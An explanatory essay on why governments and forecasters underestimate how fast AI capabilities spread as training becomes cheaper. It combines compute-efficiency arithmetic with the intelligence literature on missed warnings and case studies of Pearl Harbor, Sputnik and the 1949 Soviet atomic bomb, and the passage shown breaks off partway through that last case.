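# Why governments and forecasters miss sudden AI capability gains from cheaper training

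## What warning is, and how cheaper training spreads AI capability

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on a model, a large set of numbers called parameters that a developer adjusts by training the model on text, images or other data. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, and only a few companies can pay for the largest runs. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as researchers improve their algorithms and prepare better data. An ability that one rich laboratory develops first therefore becomes affordable for smaller companies, universities and other states, often within a few years.

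Governments base export controls, safety laws and defences against cyberattack on assumptions about who has which AI capabilities and for how long. These capabilities have repeatedly spread sooner than governments and professional forecasters expected. Explaining why requires some arithmetic about training costs and some knowledge of warning, a craft that intelligence services developed after 1945 to guard against surprise attack.

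### Forecast, warning and response

A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, whether or not anyone reads it. A warning is a judgment, given to someone who can act, that a harmful or important change may come and is worth preparing for. A response is what the recipient does about the warning.

Grabo, an American analyst who spent three decades watching for signs of war, distinguished a forecast from a warning in the textbook *Anticipating Surprise* (2002): "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". A warning is always an assessment of probabilities. Officials may demand proof, but nobody can prove in advance what an adversary will decide to do. Grabo also held that the whole effort has failed if no action follows, however good the analysis was.

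Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed about sixty years of American definitions and concluded that a warning must go explicitly to a person or office with the authority to act, and must try to convince them. Publishing a report and hoping the right official reads it is not enough. A warning that comes too late is useless, and one that comes too early may reach people before they have any options, or wear out their trust. Proctor rejects fixed time limits for this reason. A few months may be enough to prepare for a military attack, while a new technology can require decisions on research and budgets years ahead. How much notice is enough depends on how fast the threat matures and when the people responding to it make their decisions.

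Surprise can arise at any of these steps. In 1973 the forecast was wrong. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes how Israeli military intelligence watched Egypt's airfields, because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with air strikes, and judged that the Egyptian air force could not be ready before the winter. Egypt had dropped that part of its doctrine and sent ground forces across the Suez Canal in October. At Pearl Harbor in 1941 part of the trouble lay in delivery. The US Navy issued a war warning ten days before the Japanese attack, but its recipients in Hawaii had strict orders to tell as few people as possible, and the Army's intelligence staff there did not get it. (The forecast was faulty as well: naval analysts in Hawaii expected the blow to fall on Malaya. Real cases seldom fail in only one place.)

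The last step failed in Korea in 1950. American forces had detected Chinese troops in the country by late October, and according to Grabo, an interagency committee had given substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention by 15 November. But nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, finds a similar pattern before the attacks of 11 September 2001. On the public record, intelligence agencies gave a general warning of a major attack inside the United States, and officials received and believed it but did not take matching measures, which would have cost money, caused inconvenience and offended special interests.

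Davis concludes that the purpose of warning is to limit damage, and that accurate prediction is only a means to that. A householder who cannot know which night a burglar will come can still fit better locks. Similarly, a useful warning about the spread of an AI ability need not name the laboratory or the month, but it must persuade someone to prepare. Preparing is itself risky. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international assessment of AI safety, write that policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

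Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, makes a similar division, grading warnings separately on their analysis, their communication and decision makers' willingness to listen. Each is a matter of degree, and success in one may come at the expense of another. The same event can therefore surprise one government and not its neighbour. American and British agencies warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Copple notes that Germany and France were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

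In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) extend the idea beyond attack to technology. They say decision makers can be unprepared for a technology's emergence, timing, applications, longer-term effects or diffusion (its spread from the first developer to others), even after someone has warned them. With AI, the issue is most often diffusion, and its speed depends heavily on the price of training.

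### Training compute and how fast the need for it falls

Researchers measure a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-3, from the same year, took roughly a thousand times more, and its successor GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25.

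Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a given level of ability requires. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, attributes much of the improvement to better data rather than cleverer algorithms. Better data here means text that developers have filtered, or had other models write, for the tasks they care about. If improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would previously have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date.

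If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability decays exponentially:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Here C(0) is the compute that the ability requires when a model first reaches it, g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years since. Rearranging the formula gives the wait facing a developer who can afford only a smaller amount of compute, B:

t = ln(C(0)/B) / ln(g)

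The table works this out for three values of g, all of them within the range that Epoch AI's analysis treats as plausible.

| Yearly gain, g | Compute needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Wait for a developer with 1/100 of the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 33% | 3.7% | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 2.0 years |

Small differences in the growth rate of training efficiency compound quickly. A planner who believes that efficiency doubles each year, when it actually triples, will expect the poorer developer to reach a given capability more than two years later than it does.

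The formula is a simplification, chiefly because it treats g as a single number, when some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. One experiment that Epoch AI discusses compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP of compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A follower with little compute may therefore gain less from an advance than the leader did, and wait longer than the formula implies.

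The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls faster than the amount of compute required, because improvements in chips also make each unit of compute cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

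### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training only partly levels the field among developers. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training it. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which it calls the performance effect, and this benefits the richest developers as much as anyone else.

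The paper illustrates this with three developers: a large investor at the frontier, a mid-sized company, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the large investor gets there first, followed by the company and later the individual. By then, the other two have moved well beyond X. So leaders tend to discover new abilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else.

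A capability can seem to arrive suddenly even when the underlying progress is smooth. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, measured by something like a model's error at predicting the next word, from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Performance improves steadily with compute, but capabilities sometimes appear over a narrow range of performance. A lagging developer just short of the threshold may therefore need only a modest gain in efficiency to cross it.

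Pilz and colleagues deduce all this from a simple model and make no claim about the actual slope of the curves. They assume that compute is the main determinant of ability and that developers have enough data. They also assume that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers share equally in efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. The last three assumptions don't hold in practice, and relaxing them has different effects.

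Spending on frontier models has risen sharply: GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, more than twenty times the figure for GPT-3. This spending widens the leaders' advantage in performance, but it doesn't delay followers in reaching a fixed ability, because their timing depends on their own budgets and on g. For anyone worried about one particular dangerous ability, the leader's growing lead therefore matters only if the leader can use it to build defences. The lead also shrinks where performance hits a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits, because followers keep improving after leaders no longer can.

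Secrecy slows followers down. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders keep their methods private, the gains reach others through leaks, independent discovery and staff who change employers, so a follower's g may be lower than the leader's.

The assumption that developers use only what they train is the weakest of the three, and dropping it speeds up diffusion. Companies sell access to their models over the internet, but they can cut a customer off. They cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Recipients of such a model need almost no training budget, and the developer cannot take the release back. Thieves could also obtain a closed model's parameters, with the same result.

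In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which avoids much of the cost of reaching similar capability unaided. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of BERT, the language model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the training compute. Because distillation needs a strong model to learn from, it mainly helps developers who are behind catch up with the leaders.

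These routes all affect the capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a follower's model reaching it. The lag depends on the follower, since a rival company may need months where an individual needs years. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users, because that is the time society has to build defences or write rules.

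The lag is also the warning time. Suppose a government needs five years to prepare, and the developer it fears has a hundredth of the leader's compute. A warning issued on the day of discovery then leaves more than a year and a half to spare if g is 2, but comes about ten months too late if g is 3. Both figures assume that someone notices the discovery. Developers may miss a dangerous ability in their own model until after its public release, and a specialised model on the scale of AlphaFold could have a dangerous ability that no frontier laboratory had seen before.

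The trend towards cheaper training was already in print. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown reported that the compute needed to match a landmark image classifier from 2012 had fallen by 97.7 per cent in seven years. Later work extended the trend to 2022 and found a faster decline, and by 2023 Pilz and colleagues had described in general terms who would benefit and in what order. Yet in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed capabilities that Langan Riekhof and Lin judge to have been a strategic shock to American policymakers. A published trend is at best a forecast, addressed to nobody in particular. But officials have also been surprised by events they had ample warning of, which Betts, a scholar of surprise attack, attributes to disbelief among political leaders.

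## Why warnings are missed, according to the intelligence literature

Scholars and practitioners have proposed seven causes of missed warnings, including disbelief among leaders, and more than one can apply to the same failure. In his foreword to the best-known study of Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling counted as surprise the dangers that occur to nobody, those that everybody assumes someone else is handling, ordinary procrastination, and people's inability to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A list this broad can explain any failure after the fact, so an explanation is worth testing only if it implies evidence that an investigator could look for in the records and fail to find.

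### Seven explanations

*Pearl Harbor* (1962), the study that Schelling introduced, was written by Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation. It divides evidence into signals, which point to the coming event, and noise, which points elsewhere. In 1941 American agencies held signs of the attack, but also signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and it became obvious which were the signals only after the attack. If noise is the problem, collecting more information may make it worse. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), describes analysts in a crisis sorting through reports from foreign governments, newspapers, informants and psychics, some of which seem to confirm each other only because they come from the same source. Even good evidence can make analysts suspicious when there is a lot of it, because they expect an enemy planning a surprise to hide its plans better.

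Robert Jervis, a political scientist, and Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, blame people's tendency to fit new facts to what they already believe. Heuer drew on an experiment in which psychologists showed people a blurred photograph and slowly sharpened it. Those who started with the blurriest version needed a clearer picture to recognise the subject than those who started with a sharper one, because they had formed a guess and stuck to it. An analyst who has followed a problem since the first faint reports is in much the same position. Grabo takes nearly the opposite view and trusts the analysts who have tracked the early indications for months. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print: Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), Betts holds that experts usually predict better but outsiders can do better in unusual situations.

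The fixed expectations that lead analysts to miss warnings include mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will reason and choose as you would, and contempt for the rival. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* attributes the failure of 1941 largely to a faulty stereotype of Japan.

Warnings are sometimes missed because no single person has enough of the information. Wohlstetter found that the evidence pointing to the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor was scattered among several agencies, and that bureaucracy delayed some of it while security rules kept some from being passed on. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the same problem before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from sharing what they knew in time. Investigators can easily arrive at this explanation because every large organisation divides information,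 including those that give good warning.

Analysts may also suspect the truth but hold back. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid, lists pressure for consensus and "clean story lines", as well as the fear of crying wolf, being wrong and annoying superiors. Grabo adds that rigorous academic training can make it harder to commit to a judgment on evidence that tomorrow's reports may overturn. According to Davis, analysts who wait for strong evidence warn too late, but they lack credibility if they warn without it.

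Blum and Pate-Cornell (2015), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat this as a decision problem and apply it to Pearl Harbor. An analyst updates the odds as signals come in and must choose between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more. A stripped-down version of the choice shows why people wait too long. Let p be the probability of an attack, D the damage that a timely warning would avert and A the cost of a false alarm. Warning is worthwhile when

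p × D > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + D)

If a missed attack harms the country 99 times as much as a false alarm, an analyst should warn once the probability of an attack passes 1 per cent. But an analyst whose own career would suffer equally from either mistake will wait until it reaches 50 per cent. Past false alarms make another one more damaging. Israel's command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility and complained that he could not argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts cites this account in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) and received it from the scholar Michael Handel.

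Intelligence agencies can also watch for the wrong signs. Grabo traces indicator lists to the late 1940s, when analysts began to write down the activities that might precede a war. These lists favour things analysts can count, such as tanks and aircraft, over political decisions. They also rely on rivals' past behaviour. Israel's monitoring of Egyptian airfields in 1973 worked as designed, but Egypt had changed its plan.

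A warning may be correct and still achieve little. Grabo insists that decision makers must know they have been warned and must trust the people warning them. Betts thinks leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US government declassified intelligence at an unusual pace and sent the director of the CIA to Moscow. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* calls that warning a success but the response too weak to match it. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, partly blames such cases on the warnings themselves, which often lack the detail a busy official needs to act.

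Finally, the rival may hide what it is doing. Handel pointed out the paradox that the riskier an operation looks, the less its victim expects it, which makes it less risky. Grabo mentions simple tricks, such as calling a deployment an exercise or offering talks on the eve of an attack. States rarely manage to hide their long-range aims, but they can persuade a victim that they are still pursuing those aims peacefully. Commercial secrecy also removes evidence, though it isn't intended to mislead governments.

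| Explanation | Evidence for it in a given case | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Analysts had true signals on file beside contrary evidence that looked about as strong | They had few true signals, or nearly all their evidence pointed the right way |
| Fixed expectations | Estimates rested on an untested assumption, and their authors explained away facts that contradicted it | Analysts considered the alternative and gave it sensible odds |
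| Divided information | Separate offices held pieces that together supported the right conclusion | One office held all the pieces and still missed it |
| Reluctance to warn | Drafts, dissents or testimony show that analysts expected the event and softened or withheld their judgment | Private views matched the published ones |
| Wrong indicator | Watchers followed a chosen measure faithfully, and the rival succeeded without moving it | The measure moved, and people ignored it |
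| Warning without response | A clear warning reached someone with authority and workable options, who did little | No such warning arrived, or the recipient acted and the measures failed |
| Concealment | The rival hid or faked evidence that observers would otherwise have used | The decisive evidence was public |

Some of these tests are harder to apply than others. Anyone can check whether evidence was public, but the signs of reluctance to warn are in drafts and private conversations, and governments may keep those records closed for decades. Fixed expectations are also hard to tell apart from a wrong indicator, because people choose indicators that fit what they expect. Asking whether the same analysts would have understood a better measure helps to separate the two.

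### Pearl Harbor and the seventy-five-foot rule

In November 1940, British aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships anchored in Taranto harbour. Later that month, Admiral Harold Stark, the US chief of naval operations, wrote that the raid had deepened an already great concern for the fleet at Pearl Harbor. His letter appears in *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of a congressional inquiry. So the Navy's leadership had thought of the danger a year before the Japanese attack. They had to decide whether to protect the ships with anti-torpedo nets.

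A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it levels out, and in shallow water it can bury itself in the bottom. In a letter of 15 February 1941 (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941), Stark advised the Pacific Fleet that planners could assume a minimum depth of 75 feet for a successful drop, with 150 feet desirable. He gave the depth at Taranto as 84 to 90 feet, and thought the shallowness of Pearl Harbor limited the need for torpedo nets. The nets were also expensive and slow to lay, and their moorings took up about 200 yards of a crowded anchorage. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district in Hawaii, replied in March that the harbour was 45 feet deep and advised against nets, partly for that reason. Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, agreed, at least until someone developed a lighter net.

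The rule was already doubtful, because in July 1940 British aircraft had torpedoed the French battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar, where the charted depth was about 42 feet. In his letter, Stark even mentioned the double nets that the French had since placed around the ship and noted how shallow the water was.

On 13 June 1941 Stark's office withdrew the figure. In a letter to the naval districts, copied to Kimmel and now the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Admiral Royal Ingersoll wrote that American and British torpedoes had recently made initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet, and that no depth of water could guarantee an anchored ship's safety. But in the next paragraph he added that an attack in 60 feet or more was "much more likely". An officer responsible for a 45-foot harbour could use the letter to justify either installing nets or going without them,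 and the fleet remained without them.

The reassuring reading happened to be right at the time. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015) reports that Japanese torpedoes stuck in the mud during a 1939 exercise. In the summer of 1941, crews dropped them from as low as 33 feet, flying so slowly that they needed wheels and flaps down, but the torpedoes still plunged to about 66 feet.

The torpedoes plunged too deep because they rolled in the air. A torpedo's horizontal rudders can lift its nose as it enters the water if it is upright, but if it has rolled, they push it sideways or downwards. Japanese engineers fitted a gyroscope that worked two small side fins, like the ailerons on an aircraft's wings. Each metal fin measured eight square centimetres, which was enough under water but too little in air, so the engineers covered it with a wooden sleeve thirty times as large that snapped off on impact.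 The plunge fell to about 39 feet in September, and by early November selected pilots could usually keep it to 33. In a last trial with three crews, two torpedoes ran properly and the third stuck in the bottom. The Japanese navy considered that good enough. The carrier *Akagi*, which had stayed behind for the final batch, joined the attack fleet two days before the fleet sailed.

Of the entries in the table, a wrong indicator fits this case best. The US Navy judged Japanese ability by the depth of the harbour, using a 75-foot minimum drawn from American and British practice. This was a kind of mirror imaging applied to engineering. Concealment helped Japan, but the Navy had disproved its own rule six months before the attack. Even a well-placed spy would have reported in August, truthfully, that the torpedoes did not work. Washington needed an estimate of how soon Japanese engineers could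 solve the problem once they had a reason to try. Figures for training compute have the same weakness as the 75-foot rule, since they record what present methods require.

The drawbacks of the nets probably mattered too. A commander who already disliked them could cite the depth as a respectable reason not to use them.

### Sputnik, a surprise that the estimates had predicted

American forecasters did much better with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. An intelligence estimate of December 1955 predicted that the Soviets could launch a satellite by 1958, according to the American state broadcaster VOA. Another, in March 1957, judged them capable of it before the year's end, though its main subject was guided missiles, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. Ryan and Keeley (2017)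 conclude in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that President Eisenhower's administration was fully informed. Their article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates of the estimates support it.

Less than two weeks after Sputnik's launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported a severe blow to American prestige, more credible Soviet propaganda and worry among allies about the military balance. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, people knew that a satellite was possible but were surprised that a supposedly backward country launched one first.

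A National Security Council paper of May 1955 had even predicted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. The estimates were secret, but the Soviet Union had publicly announced its plans for a satellite, and Western newspapers had reported them. The launch still stunned the American public and press, but according to the CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), it did not stun the officials who dealt with policy and intelligence. Whether Sputnik counts as a missed warning therefore depends on whether the term covers a surprised public or only surprised officials.

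Leaders sometimes believe a warning and decide to accept the harm. The Eisenhower administration did little to prepare public opinion for Sputnik and created the Advanced Research Projects Agency only in 1958. But its officials could have pressed ahead with an Army rocket and preferred a slower project, so their limited response may have been a choice. Because inaction alone doesn't prove disbelief, an investigator needs some record of what the recipient of a warning thought.

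### What changes when the surprise is a technology

Most of this literature concerns attacks, which a particular rival plans and then orders on a particular day, whereas a technology may have no single planner or date. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied what it called "capability surprise". It traced these surprises to scientific breakthroughs, the rapid fielding of known technology and new uses for existing equipment. The Board separated "known surprises", which the country should have seen coming but did not prepare for, from "surprising surprises", which lay buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. A better search helps only with surprising surprises, because known surprises result from a failure to respond.

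*Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005), by a committee of the US National Academies, proposed grading each technology by how accessible it is: available off the shelf, obtainable for up to a few hundred thousand dollars, or requiring an investment of millions or more. It also proposed a scale for maturity. Analysts would first watch the research literature, then issue a warning when they saw signs of a prototype and an alert when an adversary had a working capability.

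Both scales are practical, but ratings on them go out of date. GPT-3 would have been in the most expensive class in 2020, but within two years the advertised price of matching it had fallen close to the boundary of the class below. Maturity can change even faster. Japan went from a promising torpedo test to an attack in about three months.

The CIA's training aid draws on more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010. It distinguishes sudden hostile acts from the collapse of complex systems and from "tectonic transformation", its term for slow, cumulative change such as an industrial revolution. Secrecy plays little part in tectonic change. Its drivers are usually common knowledge, but its consequences are so widely distributed that nobody grasps their scale until some event reveals it. Falling training costs look much more like tectonic change than like Pearl Harbor. If so, concealment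 and divided information should matter less in AI cases, and fixed expectations should matter more.

Langan Riekhof and Lin follow a technology through its life. They call a development a strategic technological surprise when it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and thereby requires a major response. It can arise at several points:

- the emergence of new science, such as the discovery of penicillin;
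- the timing of an innovation, as when the first Soviet atomic test came years ahead of American estimates;
- novel applications, such as hobby drones that drop grenades;
- unexpectedly fast diffusion and adoption;
- long-term secondary effects, such as the harm from asbestos;
- compounding effects, when one technology depends on others, as the internet's reach depended on cheap computers and phones.

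Timing and diffusion matter most when training gets cheaper. A government can be right about what AI will do but wrong about when, or about who will have it. Electric light took almost 70 years from Edison's bulb to reach most American households, while language models spread around the world far more quickly. Langan Riekhof and Lin also point out that a rival gaining an ability can be a strategic surprise even if the United States had it first. The arrival of a second or third developer can therefore be as serious for planners as the original invention.

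Langan Riekhof and Lin describe their framework as provisional. Under their definition, a surprise is strategic only if it warrants a major response, which they accept is partly for policymakers to decide. A government that failed to notice an important development could therefore be counted as not strategically surprised. Dates and planning assumptions written down in advance are firmer evidence of surprise than the size of the government's reaction.

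### Is failure inevitable?

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation of intelligence would prevent strategic failures. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, and rules for interpreting it conflict. Before two conflicts in the 1970s, people made opposite mistakes, and a rule that corrected either one would have encouraged the other. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the war of October 1973, people disregarded fresh indicators because analysts had played down the chance of war in their finished analysis.

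The usual remedies have similar drawbacks. Planning for the worst case multiplies false alarms, as Elazar's experience suggests. Staging a debate between advisers assumes that a leader who is not an expert can tell which side is right, and giving every side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones. Leaders also have little time to read. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, a post he held briefly, he never managed to read all the relevant analyses. Reforms introduced after a disaster tend to weaken over time. Most important for Betts, leaders usually make the decisive errors in major failures, and reforming the agencies cannot change leaders' psychology.

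Betts later distinguished between foreign adversaries, organisational shortcomings and limits inherent in the work, which the CIA's review *Enemies of Intelligence* presents as the causes of all intelligence failures. The case for pessimism depends on how much of the failure is due to the inherent limits, and a count of past failures cannot establish that. Saying that failures are inevitable means only that some will happen, whether a service misses one crisis in twenty or ten. Betts recommends incremental reform, which would make little sense if the failure rate could not change.

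The most direct reply is Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which compares failures with successes. Dahl argues that before Pearl Harbor, the Americans lacked precise intelligence about the attack, and their leaders were unreceptive to the intelligence they had. Six months later, before the Battle of Midway, they had specific information on Japanese plans, and commanders believed it. Dahl concludes that prevention requires both precise tactical warning and a recipient willing to act, and that better analysis or more imagination is not the key.

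Dahl's evidence also challenges Wohlstetter, since it implies that the signals of 1941 were too vague to act on, however much noise surrounded them. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox that researchers have drawn from Betts: accurate signals always precede a major failure, yet such failures will always occur. Dahl's evidence weakens the first claim, because a signal too vague to act on is accurate only in retrospect.

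Air University Press' review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* considers the comparison with Midway the strongest part of Dahl's case, but finds several of the shorter case studies cursory and the book too focused on the United States. By the time of Midway, Pearl Harbor had already made commanders more willing to listen to warnings, so the two conditions are hard to separate.

Dahl's findings are also hard to apply to technology because the spread of an ability, unlike an attack, has no specific place or date for precise intelligence to identify. By the time someone can name the developer and the model, the ability usually already exists. Proctor (2024) distinguishes four functions of warning: exploratory warning, which informs strategy and budgets; closer monitoring of a specific threat; tactical warning in a crisis; and explicit delivery to those who can act. Dahl's evidence concerns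 tactical warning. Research programmes and export rules take years to change, so they depend on exploratory warning, which is the least precise.

### The trouble with studying failures

The main objection to all seven explanations is that they come largely from the study of disasters. Finding that analysts felt pressure for consensus before every one of two dozen surprises would not show that the pressure caused them to miss the warnings, because they may have felt the same pressure before crises they predicted correctly. A study would have to include those crises to tell whether the pressure mattered. The CIA's training aid has this limitation because it is based only on surprises.

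Successful warnings are hard to identify, though. Grabo notes that a non-event attracts no attention, and that one can rarely prove a warning prevented anything. The historian Avi Shlaim, whom Betts cites, described a worse problem. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction looks false and discredits the analysts. Accuracy rates can also mislead. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming. He boasted of having been wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96 per cent, but he had missed both world wars.

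Hindsight also makes warnings seem plainer than they were, because investigators can read material that reached analysts too late or that analysts set aside untranslated. Investigators also sometimes get the story wrong. After Pearl Harbor, the US Navy examined the recovered torpedoes and concluded that the large wooden fins at the tail had made the attack possible. Kimmel told Congress that the Navy's best minds had failed to invent such a device. According to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum, the Japanese had added those fins in the mid-1930s to stop the torpedoes wobbling in flight, and it was the small fins further forward that made the attack possible.

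Ikani objects to how scholars judge the cases as well as which ones they choose. Scholars sort warnings into successes and failures without defining either, so they overlook warnings that limited the damage without preventing the crisis. Ikani avoids this by grading analysis, communication and receptivity separately, and the seven explanations can be grouped the same way. Noise, fixed expectations and a wrong indicator mostly damage the analysis, divided information hampers communication, and warning without response is a failure of receptivity. Reluctance to warn falls between analysis and communication, since an analyst may reach the right judgment and keep it quiet. The Sputnik case would earn a high grade for analysis, however one judges the administration's response.

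Ikani applied the typology to Britain's warnings about COVID-19, American warnings of Russian interference in the 2016 election and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea, using 23 public records to trace who warned whom and when. Performance varied across the three grades within the cases, which a single verdict would have hidden. But all three cases were surprises, and Ikani chose them partly because they were well documented. The typology better describes how a warning went wrong. Finding out which causes matter most still requires cases in which the same kind of organisation warned correctly and cases in which it raised false alarms.

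## The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949

On 6 July 1948 Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, sent President Truman a memorandum on when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. He wrote in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950, but that "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

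If "mid" means 1 July, the test came ten months before the earliest possible date and three years and ten months before the most probable one. Hillenkoetter expected the test five years after his memorandum, but it came in less than fourteen months.

Later accounts give other figures for the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin put it at five years or more and cite this memorandum, which does not support them. They may have mistaken the predicted wait for the error. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three years. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that he had been wrong by a few months, which was true only of the memorandum's earliest date. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the committee's chairman later read out the most probable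 date as well. An official who prepared for that date would have been almost four years late.

### A date that hardly moved

The CIA and its predecessor had been giving much the same answer since 1946.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
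| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one particular method | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts who wrote the first of these estimates called it "at best educated guesswork", and the last appeared three weeks after the test. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts' guess became more precise but less accurate as they refined it.

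Analysts had very little information with which to refine their estimate. Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, and the security police ran the weapons sites. Much of what got out was gossip. The CIA's *Atomic Research in the USSR*, a field report of April 1948, passed on rumours of research in Leningrad and added that nobody believed the foreign minister's claim that the country already had atomic bombs.

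The analysts turned to the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Geologists had surveyed Soviet territory before the war and found no high-grade ore, which then meant ore that was at least half uranium. The Soviets had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. The United States and Britain were buying up foreign sources, and from 1946 they and their allies restricted exports of processing equipment. According to Steury, analysts believed that the shortage of ore cancelled out any help the Soviets got from captured German scientists or from spies. This follows if ore is the bottleneck, because designing a bomb sooner doesn't help a country that lacks the uranium to build it.

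The analysts estimated the speed of the Soviet project from that of the American one. In a report of 1 June 1947, they judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that. At the same pace from June 1947, the Soviets would test one in January 1950, a date the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

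Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to Soviet timing, and that using it was a mild case of mirror imaging. Yet the worst-case estimate based on that experience put the Soviet bomb only four months too late. The official estimates were off by much more, and Steury thinks this was probably because analysts believed the embargo was holding the Soviets back.

### Calcium, ore and graphite

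The report of June 1947 also contained strong evidence that the uranium figures were wrong. Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, though the American project used magnesium instead. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun to make 500 kilograms of this calcium a day. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. According to a declassified CIA account, intelligence officers set out to learn how much calcium the plant would make, where it would go, and which ordinary German industries used any. Wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures, and in July 1947 a source supplied shipping papers for three railway cars bound for a uranium plant near Moscow.

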